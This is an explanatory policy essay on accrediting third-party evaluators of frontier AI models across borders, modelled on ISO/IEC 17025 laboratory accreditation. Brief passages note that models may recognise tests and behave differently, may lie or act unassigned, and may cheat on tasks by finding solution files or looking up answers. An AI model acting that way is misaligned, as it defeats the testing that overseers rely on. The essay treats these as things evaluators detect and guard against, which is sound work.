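# Accrediting third-party AI evaluators across borders on the model of laboratory accreditation

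## Accrediting the evaluator or accepting the result

Laboratory accreditation lets a test done in one country count in another. A national accreditation body checks that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests, accreditation bodies check one another, and a regulator abroad can then rely on the laboratory's reports without repeating the tests. In October 2025 the system included more than 114,600 laboratories and 121 accreditation bodies from 122 economies, according to the *Update from the Secretariat* of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). ILAC ran the system until the end of that year, when Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over.

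The organisations that test frontier AI models have developed without any such system. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes those within a year of the state of the art. Their developers usually sell the same model in many countries, and demand for outside testing is growing. In September 2026 executives of six large companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Governments will therefore have more and more reports from testers they have never dealt with. They could judge each report separately, or agree which testers are competent and accept whatever those testers report within their field.

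### Who tests frontier models, and for what

Evaluators give a model questions, tasks or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping somebody build a biological weapon. Others look for behavioural tendencies ("propensities"), such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. Safeguard evaluations test how well a developer's protections on a model work by trying to get round them.

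The methods vary considerably in how fully a written procedure can capture them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes those used by the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests models before and after release. At one end are automated question sets, in which a language model grades the answers against rubrics written by experts. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model in a more open-ended way, usually trying each scenario only once. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

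Few organisations do this work. Brundage and colleagues name the non-profits METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and two government bodies, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They estimate that probably only a few hundred people do it full-time. Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that promotes legislation on independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. All eight organisations that founded the AI Evaluator Forum, the field's coordinating group, in December 2025 are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

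### The chain of trust behind a toy

Under the existing system, a painted toy made in Vietnam for American shops must meet US limits on lead in paint, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces. With few exceptions, a children's product needs a passing test from an outside laboratory that the CPSC has accepted.

The chain starts with the rule and its test method, which specify what to measure and how. The next link is the laboratory. Under the federal regulation that CustomsMobile republishes, it must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, and the accreditation must include a statement of scope that names each rule or test method. The scope is the list of tests for which an accreditation body has found the laboratory competent, and it is narrow. CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory* warns buyers that acceptance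 is specific to each test, so a laboratory accepted for lead in paint may not be accepted for small parts that a child could swallow.

An accreditation body, such as A2LA in the United States or UKAS in the United Kingdom, grants that scope. Its assessors examine whether the laboratory can perform each test on the list. Proficiency testing gives them evidence independent of their own impressions. An outside provider sends the same item, say a paint sample with an agreed lead content, to many laboratories and scores each one's answer against the agreed value. ILAC counted more than 810 accredited providers of such programmes.

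Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. A team, generally of senior staff from experienced accreditation bodies, visits the body's office and assesses its operation against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. According to ILAC, the team also observes real laboratory assessments to see whether the assessors examine laboratories thoroughly enough to establish competence. Regional groups, such as APAC in Asia and the Pacific, organise most of these evaluations. A body that passes may sign the mutual recognition arrangement, whose signatories agree to treat each other's programmes and competence as equivalent. They also undertake to tell one another about significant changes, such as new key staff or the suspension of an agreement with another body.

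Global ACI (2026) describes the arrangement as one between accreditation bodies, so it obliges no government to accept anything. A government that wants to use it writes it into its own rules. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) contains a model clause requiring results to come from a body whose accreditor has signed the arrangement for the relevant standard and scope. The CPSC has such a rule, though its older wording refers to ILAC. The agency has accepted more than 600 laboratories around the world, according to its *Third Party Testing Guidance*. It can also suspend or withdraw its acceptance of a laboratory under procedures set up in its *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013).

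Once the laboratory reports a passing result, the American importer issues a certificate for the toy. The CPSC relies on an accreditation body that has assessed the laboratory, and on peers who have watched that body at work, so no American official needs to have watched the paint being tested in Vietnam.

### Accreditation, certification and designation

People often use these three terms loosely, but the differences matter for AI. All three belong to conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's official vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled.

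Accreditation attests to an assessor's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific activities, according to the ISO/IEC wording reproduced in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project. Certification is a third party's attestation that a product, management system or person meets a standard. A factory with an ISO 9001 certificate for quality management is certified, and the firm that issued the certificate may be accredited. Designation is a government's decision that a body may do assessments under a particular law. The CPSC calls its version acceptance and treats it as a separate step from accreditation. A laboratory first obtains accreditation, then registers it with the CPSC, which may or may not accept it.

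Accrediting an evaluator means confirming that it performs a stated test properly and reports what it found. This is a smaller claim than certifying a model, which the UK institute's early paper defined as giving confident assurance that a system is safe. The institute judged the science of evaluation too immature for independent tests to serve as certification, but this objection does not rule out accrediting evaluators. Similarly, a laboratory can be excellent at measuring lead while doctors still disagree about how much lead is harmful.

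Part of the objection remains, because an accreditor needs a stated test against which to judge performance. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors use different threat models, scoring rubrics and protocols, and often leave the criteria for passing or failing implicit. An accreditor could still examine an evaluator's staff and record-keeping, but would struggle to say that two evaluators with "cyber capability" on their scopes do the same thing.

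On a strict reading of the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a state institute that tests models to protect its public might be a second party rather than a third. The vocabulary defines a third party as independent of the provider and without a user interest in the object, and it lists regulators that implement consumer-protection law among the bodies that represent users. The toy regime avoids this problem by allowing several kinds of laboratory. According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*, the agency accepts independent laboratories, governmental ones, and "firewalled" ones that belong to the manufacturer. Firewalled laboratories must meet the ordinary accreditation requirements plus extra ones against undue influence.

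### One report, or every report in scope

Suppose a developer in country A finishes a model, M1, and an evaluator in A tests whether M1 can help an amateur with dangerous biology. The developer also sells M1 in country B, where the law requires an outside test of the same capability.

B could repeat the test. In the UK institute's early scheme, a light, automated round took one to two weeks from start to report. A standard round with manual work took one to two weeks of testing, and a deep round with full expert red teaming took several weeks. B would also need its own specialists and test material, and the developer's cooperation.

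If B instead accepts A's report on M1, it saves those weeks and does not need to ask the developer for access again. B has to trust only that the evaluator tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, that the report leaves out nothing important, and that the M1 on sale in B is the one that was tested. It can question the evaluator on each point without having to judge A's institutions in general. But B needs people who can read such a report critically, and a state that has them could often have run the test itself. Published accounts give these readers little help because they frequently omit details of method. B must also repeat the process when the developer releases M1.1.

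Under the other approach, B recognises the evaluator for a stated scope, such as testing biological capability by a particular method, and accepts any report within that scope. This saves more work as the number of models and states grows. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each release four versions a year, and each version needs tests in two fields. That makes forty reports a year, and if ten states each read every report, four hundred readings. Recognition replaces most of those readings with a periodic examination of each evaluator, which all ten states share. It also spares them the forty-five bilateral agreements they would otherwise need.

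In exchange, B has to trust much more than it would when accepting a single report. It must trust that the evaluator will be competent to test models that do not exist yet, that the accreditation body in A and the peers from other countries who check it can tell a sound biology evaluation from a poor one, and that the scope describes the test precisely enough to mean the same thing in A and in B. Mistakes also spread further. Wrongly accepting one report leads B to misjudge one model, whereas wrongly recognising an evaluator leads it to misjudge everything the evaluator reports until somebody notices. Other members of the arrangement make the same mistake because they rely on the same accreditation.

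B keeps its own rules under either approach. The laboratory in Vietnam tests against the American limit even if Vietnam's is different, and an evaluator in A could likewise test M1 against a threshold B sets. B could accept the finding in full and still forbid the sale.

Neither approach settles how long a result stays valid. When a manufacturer makes a material change to a toy, the changed part needs a new test. Models also change, through updates and new tools, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The UK institute also wanted new tests in a situation the toy rule does not cover, when a significant outside development, such as the release of a new agent framework (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), may let users get more out of a model that its developer has not changed.

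The case for recognising evaluators depends on whether competence in testing frontier models can be written down, checked by outsiders and found equivalent abroad. This is easy for lead in paint because the quantity is a number, the method is on paper, and a sample with an agreed value exposes a bad laboratory even if its paperwork is in order. Accreditors have less firm evidence for judging model evaluators. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to make results meaningful outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

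Peer evaluation also depends on having enough people who know the work well and have no stake in the body they are assessing. In a field of a few hundred specialists, most people qualified to assess an evaluator will have worked for one or for a developer.

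## Proposals for recognising evaluators across borders

Some proposals for accreditation in AI would license auditors inside one country. Others would have an international body judge how well each country supervises its developers, or have government institutes help write the standards. Most did not focus on recognising evaluators across borders. By late 2026 heads of government were also asking for "qualified evaluators" and "common standards", but they did not say who would decide that an evaluator is qualified.

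### Accredited auditors within one country

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed outside audits in finance, environmental protection and health for lessons for AI policy, and found that their designs differ widely. They saw accrediting auditors as one part of a larger system, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold developers to account. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, cite that work for the point that access to models, legal protection for auditors and institutional legitimacy all affect who can carry out a meaningful assessment.

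Models differ from toys most in the access a tester gets. The laboratory in Vietnam has the toy in hand, but a frontier model usually stays on the developer's computers, and an evaluator sees only as much of it as the developer or the law permits. Country B could accept that an evaluator from country A is competent and still gain little from its work, because the evaluator had deep access under A's law and has only the public chat interface under B's. A scope of accreditation that names a method would also have to name the access the method needs.

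Raji and colleagues drew on domestic regulation, which is the weak point of their design for a cross-border system. A financial regulator can make a company open its books and can discipline an auditor who misreads them. No regulator has such authority over a foreign evaluator, so the design also needs an agreement between states or between accreditation bodies. Raji and colleagues were also writing before ChatGPT, about algorithmic systems already in use.

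### Certifying countries instead of firms

A year later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed certifying states, rather than firms or AI projects, and leaving each state to supervise its own companies. States would set up an International AI Organization, which would compare each state's oversight of AI with international minimum standards and certify the states that met them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those countries. The proposal was modelled on the international organisations that deal with civil aviation, shipping and money laundering.

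In the example of M1, country B would admit the model if A held a certificate, without looking at the evaluator's staff, methods or record. This is less work for B than recognising evaluators, but B has to trust A's institutions more. A may have sound laws and a well-funded regulator but nobody who can run a good biology evaluation. Withdrawing a certificate is also blunter than withdrawing accreditation. An accreditation body can remove one test from one laboratory's scope, whereas if a country lost its certificate, all its developers would lose this route to admission, including those whose models a competent evaluator had tested.

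The new organisation would examine a national institution and trust it to supervise those under it, as peer evaluators do with accreditation bodies. Trager and colleagues also proposed trade penalties, which accreditation bodies cannot impose.

Those penalties work only if the certified group controls enough trade and chips to put those who stay outside at a disadvantage, and only if its members can agree on minimum standards. Agreement looked distant in September 2026. At a UN Security Council briefing on frontier AI that month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of that week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, places the United States and China on opposite sides of the matter.

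### Government institutes as authors of the standard

Both designs require someone to define a competent evaluation in writing. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*, Fort (2024) argued that the UK AI safety institute and its counterparts in other countries were well placed to help because they have technical staff, a mandate to work with other countries and the standing to bring national experts together. Fort proposed three groupings that could operate side by side: the countries that had signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group that added China, and one open to all states.

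An institute that wrote the standard would also test models under it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object in general to combining such roles in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Independent verification organisation (IVO) is the term in recent US bills and laws for a licensed or designated third-party assessor of AI. They want lawmakers and standards bodies to set the rules but not conduct evaluations, and they want whoever designates evaluators not to conduct them either. A state institute that drafted the criteria, tested models and advised on which private evaluators qualify would go against both recommendations.

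The institutes are also unequal. Adan and colleagues, who include Trager, coded the documented roles of all ten members of the institutes' international network in its three published joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no published record of it running a model. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. Adan and colleagues note that this does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation by itself.

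An institute that only writes tasks for others to run would be hard to accredit, because it has no testing of its own to show.

Adan and colleagues use "execution without design" for an organisation that runs tests others designed, giving the EU's AI Office as an example. They treat this as a limited form of authority, but accredited toy laboratories normally work this way. If states recognised evaluators for faithfully carrying out methods written in London or Singapore, the evaluators of many countries could become interchangeable and still have no say in what counts as dangerous. Adan and colleagues want evaluators to control priorities, methods, publication and continuity as well. That is a fair demand for countries that would otherwise only receive reports, though it goes well beyond anything a laboratory standard has tried to secure.

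### What governments asked for in 2026

The most prominent request so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September 2026. It calls for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by "qualified evaluators" who have enough access to assess the risks. It calls for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in all regions access to scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation". It also calls for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

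Recognition of evaluators would fit all of this, but the signatories did not ask for it, and their text does not mention accreditation, ISO/IEC 17025 or any recognition arrangement. "Common standards" could mean the same limits on risk, the same test methods or the same requirements for testers, and accreditation depends directly on the last two. The wish for trusted evaluation in every region comes closest to a call for recognition, since a country with no evaluators of its own could use another country's if it had grounds to trust them.

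The "verification" part could instead lead to a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends its own inspectors into states, whereas a recognition arrangement has no central inspectorate. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that relays *Politico*, Stubb prefers such a body within the UN, though he wants to keep the options open. Støre hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take up the subject.

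The first list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland appears twice, through its president and its prime minister. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing, and DCNews adds Italy and Poland. The American and British absences matter most for recognising evaluators, because the AI Evaluator Forum's founders are all in those two countries.

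Interest grew after that. By late October Støre and Stubb had held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries, according to another Romanian report, Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. That figure counts the countries that took part, not those that signed. Romania's foreign minister attended and offered to contribute to common standards, and experts from interested states are to discuss possible international mechanisms.

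France then led its own declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, dates to 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six signatory governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, and the signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

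The Paris signatories also plan a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments, in a standard format that allows comparison between models. This would help the official in country B read a foreign report, but not judge whether its authors were competent. The uniform layout might even make a weak evaluation look like a strong one.

Britain has come closer to recognising evaluators across borders through cooperation with Norway. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from a meeting on 12 November, ministers committed to explore sharing best practice on testing and evaluation between the UK institute and its Norwegian counterpart, and to promote "interoperable" governance. Sharing practice would teach the two institutes a good deal about each other's competence, but it does not commit either to accept the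 other's reports or those of private evaluators.

### Whether a finding can cross a border

Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting every finding to an "evaluation boundary". To define it, the evaluator would record the system's version, components, connected tools, permitted uses and users, the controls around it, and anything the evaluation left out. They argue that a finding should not automatically transfer to a different workflow, customer base, user population or jurisdiction, because a system's performance and risk can change with its configuration and the institution that uses it.

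This reasoning is strongest for systems in use. Their example is a model that screens job applicants in one place and drafts emails in another, where only the screening may need an outside evaluation. A hiring tool meets different laws, languages and applicants in each country, so a finding from A is weak evidence about B. Whether M1 can explain how to culture a pathogen is a different sort of question, because the model itself is the same in both countries. However, its safeguards, the tools attached to it and the languages in which people try to get round its refusals may differ.

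Kalkar and colleagues object to moving findings across borders, but a state can recognise a foreign evaluator without importing its findings. B could accept the evaluator from A as competent and ask it to test M1 as the developer sells it in B. Kalkar and colleagues already propose the main element this needs, which is designation for defined categories of work, or what an accreditor would call a scope. Under their proposal, an evaluator approved for AI tutors in classrooms would need further approval to evaluate cyber capabilities. They also hold that findings are evidence and that regulators and courts decide what follows from them.

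Recognition still loses much of its value under this objection. Evaluators would run the forty tests a year of the earlier illustration if their findings were accepted abroad, but could have to run four hundred if none were. Recognition would then save only the repeated examination of the evaluators, and so small a field could hardly run that many tests. The solution is to separate the parts of a test that depend on place from the rest. B could then accept A's finding on the underlying capability and order a smaller test of local safeguards and languages.

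Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluation teams may need local expertise in the setting or the affected community, and they suggest specialised certification by sector or region. A team with no Kiswahili speakers cannot judge how a model responds to harmful requests in Kiswahili, however good its work in English. Accreditation scopes would then have to list languages and settings as well as methods, and each addition makes it less likely that an evaluator accredited in one country covers what another needs.

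### Criteria that nobody has written yet

Kalkar and colleagues also claim that there are currently no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. This matters for recognition across borders because peers can find two national programmes equivalent only if both assess evaluators against criteria.

Kalkar and colleagues' claim about institutions is too strong, and they soften it themselves when they write that many of the necessary bodies either do not exist or have no mandate to work on IVOs. Accreditation bodies, proficiency-testing providers and a working system of peer evaluation exist for other kinds of testing, but they have not been given the task of working on IVOs and lack the technical content for it.

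The criteria do have a gap. Kalkar and colleagues, citing ISO/IEC 17025, distinguish between applying a method properly and using a method that can support the conclusion drawn from it. An evaluator could follow a cyber test exactly and still learn little about how the model would help a determined attacker. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose building up designation in stages. The designating body would first check technical and domain expertise and documented quality management, then require validated methods as these appeared. Evaluators would take proficiency tests, hidden among routine work where possible, from providers that meet ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisations that run such tests. Reviewers would also re-examine a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random, as the US regulator of financial auditors does.

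This is a sensible order in which to build a domestic system, but in the early stages "designated" would mean less to other countries than the word suggests. B would learn that an evaluator has qualified staff and keeps good records, but not whether its tests measure what it says they measure. Kalkar and colleagues also call for many new bodies, including an arbitration authority, a fund administrator and validation institutions. Most of their legislative material is American, and they do not explain how one country's designations would count in another. If each country builds its own version of this system, equivalence gets harder to establish.

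An essay for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit, makes the shortage of independent peers look worse. In it, Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva describe evaluators and developers' staff who share social networks and schools of thought about AI risk, and who may form a "monoculture". Peer evaluation guards against a national body that goes easy on its own laboratories, but it does much less against a blind spot that the foreign peers share. A rule against financial conflicts would not catch a shared blind spot either.

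Kalkar and colleagues are the most explicit of these proposers about standards. They point to ISO/IEC 17025 and 17043, and to ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify AI management systems, but they name no cross-border arrangement. Trager and colleagues propose a different kind of cross-border mechanism, which does not address individual evaluators. Raji and colleagues, Fort and the signatories of September's statement do not explicitly propose recognition, but each asks for something that recognition could provide.

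### Whether the United States has to move first

Another objection is that other states seem to have nothing to recognise until the United States settles which evaluators it considers qualified. Most frontier developers outside China are American, and so are many of the evaluators. American law is at an early stage. California will designate evaluators but not oblige any developer to hire one, Illinois requires audits but names no authority to approve the auditors, and federal bills are pending. Kratsios's remarks in New York suggest that Washington would not welcome an international framework in the meantime, and BetaKit doubts how much the Paris commitments can achieve without the two leading AI powers.

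Laboratory recognition did not have to wait for the exporting country in this way, because the demand for toy tests comes from the country where the toys are sold. A state or bloc with a large enough market could likewise require a report from an accredited evaluator before a developer sells there. An accreditation body can start a programme for AI evaluators, and have its foreign peers recognise it, without an act of Congress. Access is the harder problem, because a toy maker can post a sample to any laboratory, but an American developer would have to let a foreign-approved evaluator work on its model, and it could refuse and leave the market.

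Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, expects negotiations on any worldwide agreement to take years while AI companies carry on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks. The delay is a strong objection to a new UN institution or a scheme to certify countries, but a weaker one to recognising evaluators across borders, which can begin with one government's rule and a few accreditation bodies.

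That first rule is still necessary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents of the Paris declaration, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. Recognition makes it cheaper for a government to rely on tests that it already requires. Where no government requires them, a developer has little reason to care whether its evaluator's accreditation is recognised abroad.

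## What ISO/IEC 17025 would require of an AI evaluator

The criteria that Kalkar and colleagues found missing are specific to AI. General ones exist, and the toy laboratory in Vietnam already works under them. ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (current edition 2017), applies to any organisation that does testing, regardless of size. A team that tests AI models could therefore apply for accreditation now, but an assessor would have to work out how each clause applies to the team's work.

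Suppose a team wants accreditation for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. It gives each model 100 tasks. In each task, the model gets software tools and a deliberately vulnerable computer, and it solves the task by finding a short piece of text hidden on the computer. The model's developer pays for the test and runs the model on its own servers.

The assessor might work from PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2017), a checklist from an American accreditation body that turns the standard's clauses into yes-or-no questions. PJLA tells its assessors to record the evidence for their answers, to examine only the scope the laboratory requested, and to disregard requirements from other sources, including regulators. The assessor would check whether the team is competent at the test in that scope, and others would decide whether a law should rely on the test.

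### Clauses that carry over almost unchanged

Confidentiality is the easiest requirement to meet. A laboratory must make legally enforceable commitments to protect the information it obtains or creates during its work, and its contractors and committee members must also keep that information confidential. A team that handles unreleased models will probably have signed such agreements already. But the laboratory must also tell its customer in advance what it intends to make public, and treat nearly everything else as confidential. An evaluator that wants to publish unfavorable findings about a model would need to secure that right in its contract. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to place inside their companies.

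The team would have to write down the education, training, skills and experience each job needs, and keep records of how it selects, trains, supervises and monitors staff. It would also have to authorise particular people for particular work, such as modifying a method or approving a report. An assessor might pick an old report and ask who changed the harness (the software, prompts and settings through which the model ran) that month, and who had authorised them. Staff would also need to be able to judge how much a deviation matters, for example whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the target computer had crashed.

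The laboratory sets these competence requirements itself. Kalkar and colleagues propose adding an outside check, in which individual evaluators hold a professional certificate that they renew periodically, and an organisation's designation depends on its staff being certified. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI developers support, said testing standards should set out how evaluators find and involve subject experts. Its example was biology, with experts who held advanced degrees and had worked in laboratories. The cyber team would have to propose its own equivalent, and the accreditation body would need an assessor who knows offensive security well enough to judge it.

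The standard counts software as equipment, so an evaluation harness falls under the same rules as a spectrometer. The evaluator must verify that the harness works before using it, record its version, guard against accidental changes and withdraw it when its results look doubtful. Good software engineers already do most of this. The closest AI equivalent is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, completed in July 2026. It recommends giving every evaluation a version number and logging the model version, the provider, the exact code and all the settings.

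The standard also covers the laboratory's surroundings, and PJLA's checklist gives dust, humidity and microbial contamination as examples of what can spoil a result. The team's results can be spoiled by information the model should not have. It may have met the tasks in training, found a solution file on the test machine or looked up the answer online. The network suggests several measures, all of which an assessor could inspect: keeping test questions or answers private, cutting internet access where the task does not need it, isolating the test machines and scanning transcripts for cheating.

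ISO/IEC 17025 requires reports to be accurate, clear, unambiguous and objective, according to *Evaluation & Reporting of Results*, guidance from EDQM, the European body for the quality of medicines. An AI evaluator's report would therefore have to state how much computation the model could use for reasoning, whether its safeguards were on, and what the evaluator did to get round them.

### Clauses that need interpretation

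Impartiality is harder because the standard leaves the rules to the laboratory. The team must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from staff relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. ISO/IEC lists ownership, finances, contracts and shared personnel as possible sources, but says such relationships do not necessarily present a risk. The developer may pay for the test, as the toy maker does. Kalkar and colleagues want firmer rules. They would bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate relative hold shares in it. They would also stop evaluators from selling the company advice, and have a separate fund choose and pay the evaluator.

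One accreditation body might accept an evaluation team whose leader left the developer last year, while another might refuse it, and both could defend their reading of the impartiality clause. To treat each other's laboratories as equivalent, they need a common interpretation for AI, including how long a developer's former employees must wait before evaluating its systems.

The team also does not control the servers that run the model. If it uses a language model to grade written answers, that grader counts as equipment, and someone else may run it too. PJLA's checklist applies the equipment requirements to equipment outside the laboratory's permanent control, so the team would need evidence that the servers deliver the model it names in its report. The network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, because they compress it or limit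 how much text it can take in. It advises evaluators to run a small exploratory set of tasks and compare the results with the developer's published scores or other evaluations.

An assessor could reasonably find this check weak. The network suggests two to five items for the exploratory set, and with five items a score moves in steps of 20 points. The check also uses the developer's own number as a reference for the outside evaluator who is supposed to test that number independently.

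BMTA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 ensuring the validity of results* (2021), from a British association for measurement and testing, reproduces the eleven checks in the standard's clause on the validity of results and notes that laboratories need not do them all. Some suit the team well. It can repeat tests, which is worthwhile because a model's answers vary even at the setting that should make them most predictable. It can also have two colleagues prepare the same model separately and compare their scores, or test a model without knowing which one it is. Retesting a retained item is more awkward, because the team has only its logs once the developer withdraws a model, whereas a toy laboratory can keep a painted block.

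*Data Quality*, from the US accreditation body ANAB, confirms that accredited laboratories must also compare their results with those of other laboratories. For AI evaluators, such comparisons depend on exercises in which several teams test the same model.

The standard has separate rules for opinions, which the team would often give. "The model solved 60 of 100 tasks" is a result, whereas "This model could help a moderately skilled criminal break into a hospital" is an opinion. Only staff whom the laboratory has authorised to give opinions may release one. An assessor can check the authorisation and ask how the person reached the view, but has no agreed method to compare the reasoning with, because the network's document explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results.

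### Traceability and the search for a written method

There is no agreement on what metrological traceability means for AI. Traceability is an unbroken chain of calibrations that links a measurement to a reference, with each calibration adding to the stated uncertainty. A measurement of lead can be traced to the International System of Units in this way, but cyberattack ability has no unit of measurement.

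Where the international units cannot apply, ISO/IEC 17025 allows two alternatives, according to PJLA's checklist. A laboratory can use reference materials with certified values, which for AI would mean tasks or models with known properties. It can also use specified methods or consensus standards that are clearly described, accepted as fit for their intended use, and backed up by suitable comparison. An AI evaluator could therefore do without a unit if it had a sufficiently well-established written method.

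NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers tests that software scores, and its three parts deal with defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals and suitably qualified claims. NIST calls the practices preliminary and accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

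Comments on the draft point out gaps that matter for accreditation. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says the draft lacks guidance on when to retest and on using results for certification. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy.

The network's document builds on the NIST draft and addresses third-party evaluators directly. It is strongest on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. It recommends dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping sets. Evaluators explore with a handful of tasks, tune their prompts on 70 to 80% of them, and use the remaining 20 to 30% once, for the score they report. A team that tunes and reports on the same tasks will overstate the model's performance, and the network calls this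 one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An assessor could check the logs for it.

But the document covers only ready-made tests, mostly of capability, with automatic grading. It does not cover writing new tests, probing safeguards, measuring propensities or studying how much a model helps human users. It also excludes tests of agents, such as the cyber team's. The network says that many of the document's practices still apply to agent tests, and it points evaluators to other work, including the NIST draft and a protocol by METR. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network plans to give agents particular attention in its next round.

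Neither document would work as the specified method in a scope of accreditation. Both help an evaluator make and record sensible choices, but two teams could follow all the advice and still choose different tasks and budgets and get different scores. Laboratories can be interchangeable only if the method fixes those choices.

Standards bodies are reluctant to prescribe test methods. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a general standard, explains that the field is developing too rapidly for specific or technical prescriptions. NIST plans to submit the eventual draft to the American committee that contributes to ISO and IEC. In August 2026 it also released a draft framework that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations build their own evaluations in four stages instead of relying on one-size-fits-all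 tests. This may well give those organisations better evaluations, but it also produces methods that differ from one laboratory to the next, and an accreditor needs consistent methods.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) includes an overview of testing AI systems, and related parts cover validation, red teaming and prompt-based systems. The series could eventually supply methods for an evaluator's scope of accreditation, but the overview alone cannot.

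### What 60 tasks out of 100 establishes

The standard has a clause on evaluating measurement uncertainty, and the team can calculate one component, sampling error, by hand. If the model solves 60 of its 100 tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that kind, tried once each and independent of one another, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Halving its width would take 400 tasks.

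If the team has only 100 tasks, following the network's advice on splitting them makes the interval wider. After tuning, the team might have 25 tasks left for the final score. If the model solves 15 of those, the score is still 60%, but the interval runs from about 41% to 79%. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

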